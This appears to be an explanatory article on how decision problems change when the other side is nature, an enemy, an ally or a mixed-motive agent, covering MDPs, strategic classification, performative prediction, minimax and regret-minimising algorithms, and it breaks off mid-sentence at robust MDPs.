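# How decision problems differ when the other side is nature, an enemy, an ally or an agent with its own aims

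## What can stand on the other side of a decision?

In a decision problem, an agent chooses an action whose worth also depends on whatever is on the other side. Computer science usually models the other side as a process with no aims, such as the weather or a stream of data; as an enemy, which gains exactly what the agent loses; or as an ally, which wants the same outcome as the agent. Game theory also covers agents whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict, such as a landlord and a tenant who both want the flat let but disagree about the rent. The choice of model determines what counts as a good action, and a method that has a guarantee under one model can lose it under another.

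The clearest difference is whether the other side responds to the agent's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock with kicking a person. Somebody who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know the rock's mass, the slope, and how firmly the rock sits in the ground, none of which depends on the plan. A person may dodge or hit back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do.

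The same article describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. If these are the only dangers, the frequencies are all he needs to know, and he takes the safe bridge. The article then adds an armed pursuer on the far bank, who shoots him if she is waiting at the bridge he crosses. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can anticipate that too, and every further step in his reasoning, without end.

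### The basic terms

An agent, in this theory, is anything we can usefully describe as choosing actions to get more of some quantity. That quantity is its payoff, which economists also call utility and computer scientists call reward. The definition doesn't require a mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists bears, bees, firms and countries alongside people. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, while a mixed strategy picks an action at random, with a set probability for each.

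A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff against the others' given strategies, so it can change when their strategies do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows this by fixing the strategy of one of two hunters, who each hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag yields 4 for each hunter if both do it and 1 for a hunter who does it alone, while hunting hare always yields 3. If the partner always hunts stag, the other hunter's best response is stag, which yields 4 rather than 3. If the partner always hunts hare, the best response is hare, which yields 3 rather than 1.

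In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing strategy alone. The two hunters have one such equilibrium when both hunt stag (4 each) and another when both hunt hare (3 each). An equilibrium need not be unique or give a good outcome.

The bridge game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever bridges the two people choose, one of them would do better by switching. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the cobra bridge 37%, while the pursuer waits at them about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. He uses the cobra bridge most, although it is the most dangerous, because she guards it least. He then has the same 59.5% chance of getting across at every bridge, and she has the same chance of stopping him wherever she waits, so neither can do better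 by changing the mix.

An action is dominated if another action gives the player a better outcome whatever the other players do. No dominated action appears in a Nash equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement among theorists that avoiding such actions is a minimum requirement of economic rationality.

### One frame for all the cases

Every kind of other side described so far fits into one mathematical framework, the stochastic game, also called the Markov game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953 and Michael Littman's 1994 formulation for reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. A stochastic game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function.

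In each round, the n agents each pick an action in the current state s. The joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) and the state determine each agent's reward, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the probabilities T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) of the next state s′, where the next round begins. Each agent tries to make its own total reward large. This total is usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

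The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* gives the example of a lake that many people fish to feed their families. In this frame, the state is the stock of fish, an action is the size of a day's catch, the reward is the food a family brings home, and the transition function describes how fast the remaining fish breed.

Removing parts of the game gives the simpler models. With one family on the lake, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent acting over time. With several families and a stock that returns to the same level every morning, the game has only one state and is a repeated game. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) defines an MDP as a stochastic game with only one agent, and a repeated game as a stochastic game in which the agents face the same table of payoffs in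 every round. If the families fish for a single day, the game is just one table of payoffs, which game theorists call a normal-form game.

The rewards alone determine whether the others are allies or enemies. If the families pool their catch and share it equally, they all receive the same reward, and they are playing a common-payoff game. If two families instead divide a fixed daily quota, small enough to leave the stock unharmed, every fish one lands is a fish the other loses. Subtracting half the quota from each family's reward makes the two rewards exact opposites without changing anyone's best choice, so this is equivalent to a zero-sum game. On the ordinary lake, where each family eats what it catches, everyone wants fish to remain next year, but each family would rather the others held back. This is a mixed-interest, or general-sum, game. The Cooperative AI Foundation puts virtually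 all human interactions in this class, including those within a family or a sports team.

The class of problem also matters for learning. Shoham and colleagues surveyed the field in 2006 and found that attempts to extend single-agent reinforcement learning to several agents had worked well in zero-sum and common-payoff repeated games, but less well in general-sum stochastic games.

Another agent can also be treated as part of nature. Garrido-Merchán gives the exact condition: if all the other agents keep to fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP. Averaging over the others' actions gives the transition probabilities and rewards of this MDP, and its optimal policy is a best response to the others' policies. For example, someone deciding how much to fish from a lake can treat a neighbour who always takes ten fish a day as a fixed daily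 loss of fish. The equivalence no longer holds once the neighbour starts to learn and changes policy.

### A small game with three easy answers

A game from Shoham and colleagues is small enough to try against each kind of other side. One player picks a row, Up or Down, and the other picks a column, Left or Right, at the same time. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
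| **Up** | 1 | 3 |
| **Down** | 2 | 4 |

Suppose first that a random process picks the column, choosing Right with probability q. Up then earns 1 + 2q on average and Down earns 2 + 2q, which is 2 and 3 if the process is a fair coin. Down earns exactly 1 more for every value of q, so the row player can choose it without knowing q.

If an enemy picks the column, it picks Left, which lowers the row player's payoff by 2 whichever row she has chosen. She then gets 1 from Up and 2 from Down. Mixing does not help, because if she plays Down with probability p, her guaranteed expected payoff is 1 + p, which is highest when p = 1. An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and here it is 2.

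An ally with the same payoffs picks Right. Up would earn 3 and Down earns 4.

The answer is Down each time because Down dominates Up, so the row player doesn't need to find out what she is facing. But this argument compares Up with Down within one column at a time, so it assumes that the column stays the same when the row changes. A coin satisfies that condition. The enemy and the ally also satisfy it in this game, because Left is worst for the row player in both rows and Right is best in both, so the enemy always chooses Left and the ally always chooses Right. A column player with its own aims might prefer one column when it expects Up and the other when it expects Down. The row player's settled habit would then affect which column it chooses, and the answer can change. Whether it does depends on the column player's payoffs, which none of the three calculations used.

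### Telling a friend from a foe

An agent is rarely told which of these situations it is in. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, included this problem in a set of simple test environments for learning agents. Ordinary trial and error was enough to find the reward in a neutral room, but the agent had to randomise in a hostile one. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, proposed a definition of friendly and hostile that can be checked against data. They argued that the word "adversary" had a clear use in game theory only for zero-sum games, and they wanted a definition that did not start from the other side's payoffs.

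Their example uses two-armed bandits, slot machines with two levers. In every round the machine secretly places one reward behind one of the two arms, and the agent gets it by pulling that arm. The agent plays 1,000 rounds choosing an arm by a fair coin flip each time, and another 1,000 pulling arm 1 five hundred times and then arm 2 five hundred times. Each arm gets about half the pulls either way, so a machine that ignores the agent's strategy will give about the same average reward both times. If the average changes, the machine is reacting to how the agent plays. The machine is friendly if the average is higher under the predictable strategy and hostile if it is lower.

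A single number, β, describes the attitude. The machine starts from a baseline, the probabilities Q(z) with which it would place the reward behind each arm z if it knew nothing about the agent. It then shifts those probabilities according to the payoff U(z) that the agent's strategy would earn from each placement:

P(z) is proportional to Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)).

A positive β moves the reward towards where the agent is likely to look, a negative β moves it away, and β = 0 leaves the baseline unchanged. The size of β measures how strongly the machine can react. The formula reflects a trade-off between raising or lowering the agent's expected payoff and a penalty that grows as the machine departs from its baseline.

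Ortega and Legg gave all four of their machines the same baseline, 40% for arm 1 and 60% for arm 2. Take the friendly machine, with β = 1, while the agent keeps pulling arm 1. The weight on arm 1 becomes 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the weight on arm 2 stays at 0.6, so the reward now sits behind arm 1 in 64% of rounds. While the agent keeps pulling arm 2, the same sum gives 80%. The predictable agent therefore averages 0.72. Working through the formula for each machine gives these expected rewards per round:

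| Machine | β | Coin flips | 500 pulls of each arm in turn | Arm 2 every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B, friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| C, hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| D, very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

An agent would want to know which machine it faces because, as the last column shows, always pulling arm 2 beats flipping a coin on machines A and B but does worse on C and D. Acting predictably makes it easier for a friend to help the agent, but also for an enemy to harm it.

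In a further experiment, Ortega and Legg used a machine with four arms and gradually moved β from −3 (hostile) to 3 (friendly). The arm with the highest average payoff also had the steadiest payoff. Near zero, the agent did best by mostly pulling that arm. In hostile settings, it had to mix its choices among the arms. In friendly settings, its choices became predictable again, but as β rose, the best arm switched to ones with lower averages and wider spreads, because a friendly machine can more easily shift a widely spread payoff upwards. An agent that treated a strongly friendly machine as nature would therefore stay on the wrong arm.

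The definition describes a single round and takes the agent's strategy, the machine's baseline and β as given. Estimating β from a record of play is harder, and Ortega and Legg note that it needs further assumptions, such as that the environment's behaviour is stationary. They also suggest a check that does not require β, which is to compare rounds in which the agent pulled the same arm and see whether the placement of the reward still varies with the agent's strategy. In a passive environment it cannot, because only the pull reaches the machine. If it does vary, the environment has information about the agent's private policy.

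Comparing average rewards can also fail to distinguish a friend or an enemy from an indifferent column, as it does in the Up and Down game. Suppose the column follows the same formula from an even baseline. It plays Right 88% of the time with β = 1 and 12% of the time with β = −1. Right pays the row player 2 more than Left in both rows, so these percentages stay the same whether she flips a coin or plays each row for half the rounds in a fixed order. Her average reward is also the same either way, so the comparison makes a friend, an enemy and a weighted coin all look indifferent. A column player with its own payoffs may have no single place on the β scale, because its reaction to one of her habits can help her while its reaction to another hurts her. Setting β halfway between friend and foe only describes a column that does not react.

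## What can a learner count on when the environment wants nothing?

The easiest environment to learn from produces examples the same way whatever the learner does. A spam filter has such an environment if tomorrow's emails come from the same mix as last month's and no email depends on the ones before it. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same fixed probability distribution.

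Because the draws are independent, unusually high and low values tend to cancel, so the average of many examples settles near the true mean. Because the distribution stays the same, that mean also describes the examples still to come. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 how fast the average settles. If n independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most

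2 · exp(−2nt²).

Suppose a filter misclassifies 80 of 1,000 emails not used in its training, an error rate of 8%. For n = 1,000 and t = 0.05, the bound is 2 · exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The error rate in a sample of this size is therefore very unlikely to be off by 5 percentage points or more, so the filter's error rate on future emails is probably between 3% and 13%. This can be calculated without knowing the distribution. Halving the margin takes four times as many emails.

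The bound also helps when choosing among many filters. With 1,000 filters and 2,400 test emails, the probability that any measured error rate is off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1,000 × 2 · exp(−12), or about 1.2%. But if spammers study the filter and rewrite their messages, past and future emails come from different distributions, and the old error rate may not predict the new one.

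### When an action changes what comes next

When emails are i.i.d., a filter's classification of one doesn't affect the next. In a Markov decision process, an action can also change the state, so an agent may have to give up reward now to get more later. For example, an agent might face two states, A and B. In A, staying gives a reward of 1 per round and moving to B gives 0. In B, the agent can only stay, which gives a reward of 2 per round. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

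The Bellman equation gives the value of a state, which is the most an agent can expect to earn from there on:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For B, the equation is V(B) = 2 + 0.9 · V(B), so V(B) = 20. Moving from A to B is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staying for one round and then moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the agent should move at once, and V(A) = 18.

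In larger problems, a computer can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly. Starting from zero gives:

| Updates | V(A) | V(B) | Better action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stay |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | stay |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | move |
| 50 | 17.90 | 19.90 | move |

The guesses always converge to the same values, whatever the starting point. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most 0.9d after an update, because the update multiplies each guess by 0.9 and taking the maximum cannot widen the gap. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

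Q-learning does something similar for an agent that doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth in each state, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. If all estimates start at zero and α = 0.5, staying in B twice raises the estimate for staying there to 1 and then to 1.95.

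The estimates converge to the true values in any finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and if α shrinks slowly enough to correct early errors but fast enough to average out randomness. In the example, an agent that stays in A first and then always picks the action with the highest estimate will never move, because its estimate for moving remains zero, so it earns 10 instead of 18. The guarantee also no longer holds when other agents are learning, because the rewards and transitions then keep changing.

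### Four things a lone agent can rely on

Each state in an MDP has exactly one optimal value. Several policies may achieve it, but the agent does equally well with any of them.

At least one optimal policy is deterministic. As Garrido-Merchán explains, the expected payoff from choosing among actions at random is a weighted average of their payoffs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. In state A, a coin flip between staying (17.2) and moving (18) is worth 17.6. The fugitive at the three bridges had to randomise only because his pursuer was trying to predict him.

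Extra options do no harm, because the agent can ignore them. If A gains a new action that pays 1.5 and keeps the agent in A, V(A) is still 18. If the new action pays 3, V(A) rises to 30.

Free information does no harm either. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and someone rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 3. Without a forecast, she leaves the umbrella at home, and her average inconvenience is 0.9. Now suppose she first sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either weather. When it predicts rain, the chance of rain is 63% and she takes the umbrella. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of rain is 10% and she leaves it. Her average inconvenience falls to 0.56. A worthless forecast would have left her choice and her average inconvenience unchanged.

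A learner who sees a signal before choosing can expect to do at least as well as she would without it, because she can pick the best action for each signal and is always free to make the choice she would have made anyway. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with separate proofs of this result and extends it to evidence that is itself uncertain. Good published his proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

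The result holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, such as "somewhere between 20% and 40%". The proof also assumes that gathering information does not change the facts that matter for the decision. Checking a forecast does not affect the weather, but other players may respond to what an agent knows or can do, and then both information and options can leave the agent worse off.

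### When people react to the rule

Much data comes from people who have a stake in the prediction. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to select pupils, but this would work only until parents found out and bought books that nobody reads.

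In their model, an institution called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A person, called Contestant, sees the rule and may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes the change if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdict to be correct for his original features.

Suppose each book costs 0.05, and the school wants exactly those families that own at least 100. If it publishes a threshold of 100, every family with 61 or more gets in, because 39 extra books cost only 1.95. A threshold of 139 solves this, because families with 100 books will buy another 39, while families with 99 would need 40, which cost 2 and are not worth buying. The higher threshold would wrongly reject many families on the old data, but it selects the right ones after they have reacted. However, families with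 100 to 138 books, whom the school wanted anyway, must buy books they don't need.

Earlier work on adversarial learning had used zero-sum games. Hardt and colleagues thought these fit poorly because a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits the student. They found an efficient, near-optimal learning algorithm for costs like those of the books, where the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

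People's reactions to a rule can also remove the guarantee that enough examples will lead to a good one. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs an extremely simple class of rules that is no longer learnable once people respond. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives a more favourable result for cases where people's responses improve their outcomes, as when children read the new books. The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to the number of features. But this result assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features, which is false if the new books go unread.

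### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalised the problem so that it no longer depends on anyone's motives. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once an institution deploys a predictive model θ. Strategic classification, in which people game the model, is one example, but the data can also change without gaming. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

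Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ. It is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.
- A model θ* is performatively optimal if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. Here each rival faces the data that it would bring about itself.

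The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same calculation applies to a website that predicts what share of visitors will finish a video and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is high. Suppose that 70% finish it when the prediction is 50%, and that each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the true share by 2 points. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a visitor finishes and 0 otherwise.

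| Prediction | Share who finish | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

A site that starts by predicting 70% and retrains on each new batch of data will predict 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. The optimal prediction, 83.3%, is too high, but it has a lower loss because it pushes more people to finish, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are further from an even split. It is optimal only in terms of the site's loss, which doesn't account for the viewers' interests. If the site retrained from 83.3%, its prediction would fall to 76.7% and then move back towards 75%.

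Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the whole problem is still formally an MDP in which each action is the deployment of a model. But data collected under one model do not show how another would perform. An institution can check that a model is stable from the data that model produces, but to find the optimal model it generally has to explore how people would respond to many others. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) relate a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, since it is a best response to the current data. They relate an optimal model to the best commitment, a strategy that the institution fixes first while anticipating the reaction.

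### How strong can the reaction be?

Retraining converges in the video example, as repeated updating does in an MDP, because each round shrinks the distance to the stable point, in this case to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general if the loss is smooth (its slope never changes suddenly) and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and a number ρ is below 1. This number is higher when a small change in the model causes a large shift in the data, and lower when the loss curves more steeply around its minimum. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that stable models can be far from optimal without such conditions.

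Retraining can also cycle forever. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, which we can read as a traffic forecast, the model predicts a road's congestion on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is 0.5 or more, all drivers stay away and congestion is 0, but if it is lower, they all take the road and congestion is 1. Retraining on the latest data therefore keeps alternating between predictions of 1 and 0, and no single prediction is stable. Sudden jumps like this occur in practice. Wisconsin public schools, for example, predict which pupils will graduate, and pupils just below the cutoff for extra help are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

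Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that strong reactions can make even an approximately stable model hard to find. Once ρ is slightly above 1, the task can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, which has no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by letting the institution choose at random among several models. It uses external regret, which is how much worse the deployed models did than the best single model would have done on the same data. If average regret falls towards zero, a random choice among the models used so far becomes stable, however people respond. On the congested road, retraining on all past data rather than just the latest gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33,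 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. But external regret doesn't account for how a different model could have changed the data. A video site that always predicts 75% has no external regret, even though predicting 83.3% would have led to different data and a lower loss.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) instead assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose two videos have underlying qualities of 6 and 3, and the minutes people watch equal quality plus three times the predicted minutes. If predictions start at zero, ordinary retraining predicts 6, 24 and then 78 minutes for the first video, growing without limit. Adding a penalty of five times the squared prediction to the loss changes these to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, while the second video's prediction approaches 1. The predictions have the same ratio as the qualities, but they are far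 too low, since people watch for 12 and 6 minutes. Hardt shows how to correct the scale using two successive updates. However, the ratio can change if predictions affect some videos more than others. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a stronger penalty can eliminate meaningful equilibria.

Institutions often have less information than these results assume. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining on such data can lose its guarantee of reaching a stable model. Margins of error also need new theory when a model's predictions change the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derived confidence intervals for this case in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) links the validity of such statistical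 guarantees to the strength of the feedback, which also determines whether retraining converges.

An institution may not know whether its predictions affect the outcomes it predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving different groups different predictions and comparing what happens to them. The test works in many cases, but it can miss a small effect if there are too few people to compare, and varying predictions for a test may be unethical in fields such as palliative care.

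## What changes when the other side is an enemy, or is assumed to be one?

Computer scientists use "adversary" to mean either a real opponent with opposed aims, such as the other player in a chess game, or an imaginary one in a proof. If a method provably works even when an adversary picks the data, it works on any data, including data that nobody picked. Wind has no aims, but an engineer who designs a bridge for the worst possible wind is reasoning in this second way.

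A worst-case guarantee covers both an actual enemy and an assumed one, but it matters more against an actual enemy. If a faulty lock opens for one wrong key in 10,000, somebody who tries a wrong key by mistake will almost certainly stay outside, while a burglar who can try every key will get in. *Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE* argues that this is a difference in kind. One list of items is enough to show that a knapsack can be packed with sufficient value within a weight limit, but showing that a player can force a win at Reversi requires a plan that answers every possible reply at every turn. The essay places high-reliability engineering in between, because the design must survive many conditions but nothing is searching for the one that breaks it.

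Playing against an enemy differs from playing against a random nature in how often the agent will meet its own weak spots. Computational difficulty doesn't separate the two cleanly because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, games against a random nature can be as hard to compute as games like Reversi.

### The minimax theorem

The following game has a real enemy in it. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever she gains.

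| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 1 |
| **Down** | 0 | 2 |

Up guarantees her 1 and Down guarantees her 0. If she plays Up with probability p, she earns 3p on average against Left and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p against Right. The first number rises with p and the second falls, so her guarantee is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/2. A coin flip guarantees her an average of 1.5, which is more than either row alone guarantees.

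The column player can make the same calculation. If he plays Left with probability q, she earns 1 + 2q from Up and 2 − 2q from Down. These are equal at q = 1/4, where she gets 1.5 whatever she does. She can't be sure of more than 1.5, because he can choose that probability.

Without randomising, it matters a great deal who commits first. If she has to announce a row, he picks the worse column for her and she gets 1. If he has to announce a column, he announces Right and she gets 2. With mixed strategies the gap disappears, because she gets 1.5 whether she announces her mix or he announces his. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If A is the table of payoffs and x and y are the two players' mixes, then

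max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

This is the minimax theorem, and the number on both sides is the value of the game. The row player loses nothing if the enemy learns her mix, as long as he doesn't see how the coin lands before he moves.

The theorem also removes the problem of choosing among equilibria. Suppose a zero-sum game has two, and she plays her part of one while he plays his part of the other. Her strategy still guarantees her the value and his still prevents her from getting more, so neither can gain by switching, and the new pair is an equilibrium too. In the stag hunt, however, if one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium, the first hunts stag alone and gets only 1.

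Finding an equilibrium is easy by the standards of the field. The row player wants the largest v for which 3p ≥ v and 2 − p ≥ v, one constraint for each column, with p between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers solve such problems efficiently even with many thousands of actions. The column player's problem is the mirror image, called the dual, and has the same optimal value.

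Of the four things a lone agent can rely on in an MDP, only the deterministic policy is lost here. The value is still unique. A new option can't lower the row player's guarantee, because she can ignore the option and the guarantee already allows for any response from the enemy. Free information can't lower it either, even when the enemy knows she has it.

All this extends to zero-sum games with several states. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the corresponding theorem, which states that the value is unique and that each player has an equilibrium policy that depends only on the current state and time step. When the game and its probabilities are known, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method finds the value by repeated updating, as in an MDP, but uses the value of a small matrix game in each state instead of the maximum over the agent's own actions.

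### Doing well against whatever comes

Equilibrium play can miss easy wins against a predictable opponent. Liu and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. A player following the equilibrium strategy chooses each action a third of the time and breaks even on average, although a player who noticed the pattern could win nearly every game.

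External regret, which the previous section applied to predictive models, measures this missed opportunity. In a game, it compares the learner with the best single action against the same moves:

Regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the two sides' actions in round t and u is the learner's payoff. Over 1,000 games, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing paper would have won the first 500 and drawn the rest. The equilibrium player expects a total of 0, so her expected regret is 500. A learner who switches from paper to scissors at the right moment earns 1,000, and her regret is −500. Low regret is therefore a modest aim, since it only asks a learner to match the best action that never changes.

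Even so, no deterministic rule can achieve it against an enemy who knows the rule. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the enemy can give a payoff of 0 each round to the action the rule is about to pick and 1 to each of the others. The learner then earns nothing. But the rule must have picked at least one action no more than 1,000 times, and playing that action every round would have earned at least 9,000.

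Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, avoids this by randomising. It works for N actions with payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe what each action i would have earned in that round, gᵢ.
4. Multiply the weight of each action i by exp(η · gᵢ) and return to step 2.

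The number η sets how fast the learner reacts. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret after T rounds is at most

√((T ln N) / 2).

For T = 10,000 rounds and N = 10 actions, η is about 0.043 and the bound is 107, or about 0.011 per round. An action that has earned 50 more than each of the other nine has 8.6 times the weight of each, and the learner picks it 49% of the time. With a lead of 100, the learner picks it 89% of the time. Raising the number of actions from 10 to 1,000 increases the bound only to 186.

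The proof tracks the sum of the weights. This sum starts at N and must end up at least as large as the weight of the best action, exp(ηG), where G is that action's total payoff. In each round, by a lemma of Hoeffding's, the logarithm of the sum grows by at most η times the learner's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Putting the two together gives

Regret ≤ (ln N) / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is the loss from learning slowly, and the second is the loss from overreacting. The chosen η makes them equal, at about 54 each in the example. The argument doesn't require the payoffs to come from any distribution, fixed or changing.

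### How much the enemy knows, and how much the learner sees

An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves in advance, while an adaptive one chooses each move after seeing what the learner did before. Hedge's bound holds against both if we take the learner's payoff in each round to be the average over her random draw. But external regret means less against an adaptive adversary because, as with the video site, it leaves out how the other side would have reacted to a different choice. Policy regret, discussed in a later section, includes that reaction.

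Hedge also requires the payoff of every action, including those the learner didn't take. In an adversarial bandit problem, she sees only the payoff of the action she took. The standard solution, Exp3, estimates the loss of every action, where a loss is 1 minus the payoff. It divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that action and records 0 for the others. If an action with a 10% chance of being picked has a loss of 0.4, Exp3 records a loss of 4 when it picks the action and 0 when it doesn't, which averages out to 0.4. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, and the bound on expected regret against an oblivious adversary grows to √(2TN ln N), which in the example is 679 instead of 107.

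Games with many states are harder still. Known algorithms still achieve low regret if an adversary can change the rewards of an MDP but not its transitions. Liu and colleagues studied games in which the opponent's actions also affect the state. They constructed a small game in which the opponent follows one fixed policy that depends on the history of play. If the learner sees only the opponent's actions, her regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of games played until that number is on the order of 2 to the power H, where H is the number of moves per game. For 30 moves, that is about a billion games. The difficulty comes from the opponent's memory, which acts like a hidden state.

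Learning gets easier if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each game. The learner's regret, measured against the best policy that looks only at the current state, can then grow as slowly as the square root of the number of games. Liu and colleagues showed that the computation is still intractable in general. Securing the value of the game is much easier, and R-max, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, comes close to it without knowing the game in advance. A learner facing an enemy in a long game can therefore expect to get roughly the value of the game, but she can't count on fully exploiting the enemy's mistakes.

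### From low regret to minimax play

If two low-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies will approximate an equilibrium, even though regret is defined without reference to equilibrium. Suppose each has an average regret of at most ε, and the row player has earned an average of g per round. At least one row earns the game's value v or more against the mix of columns her opponent has used, so her low regret means that g is at least v − ε. The column player's low regret means that no fixed column would have held her average strategy below g − ε. Her average strategy therefore guarantees her at least v − 2ε.

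In the game with the value of 1.5, the payoffs span 3 points and each player has two actions. After 10,000 rounds of Hedge against Hedge, the regret bound is 177 for each player, or 0.018 per round, so the row player's average mix guarantees at least 1.46. This result applies to averages, and the strategies the two learners use at any given moment may keep circling the equilibrium without settling.

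For games too large for a linear program, one can therefore have a program play itself and keep the average of its strategies. To check the result, one can compute its exploitability, which is how far its payoff against a best response falls below the value of the game. Always playing Up guarantees 1 in a game worth 1.5, so its exploitability is 0.5. The even mix has an exploitability of 0.

### Pessimism when nobody is hostile

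Planners also imagine an enemy when they are unsure how the world works. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set:

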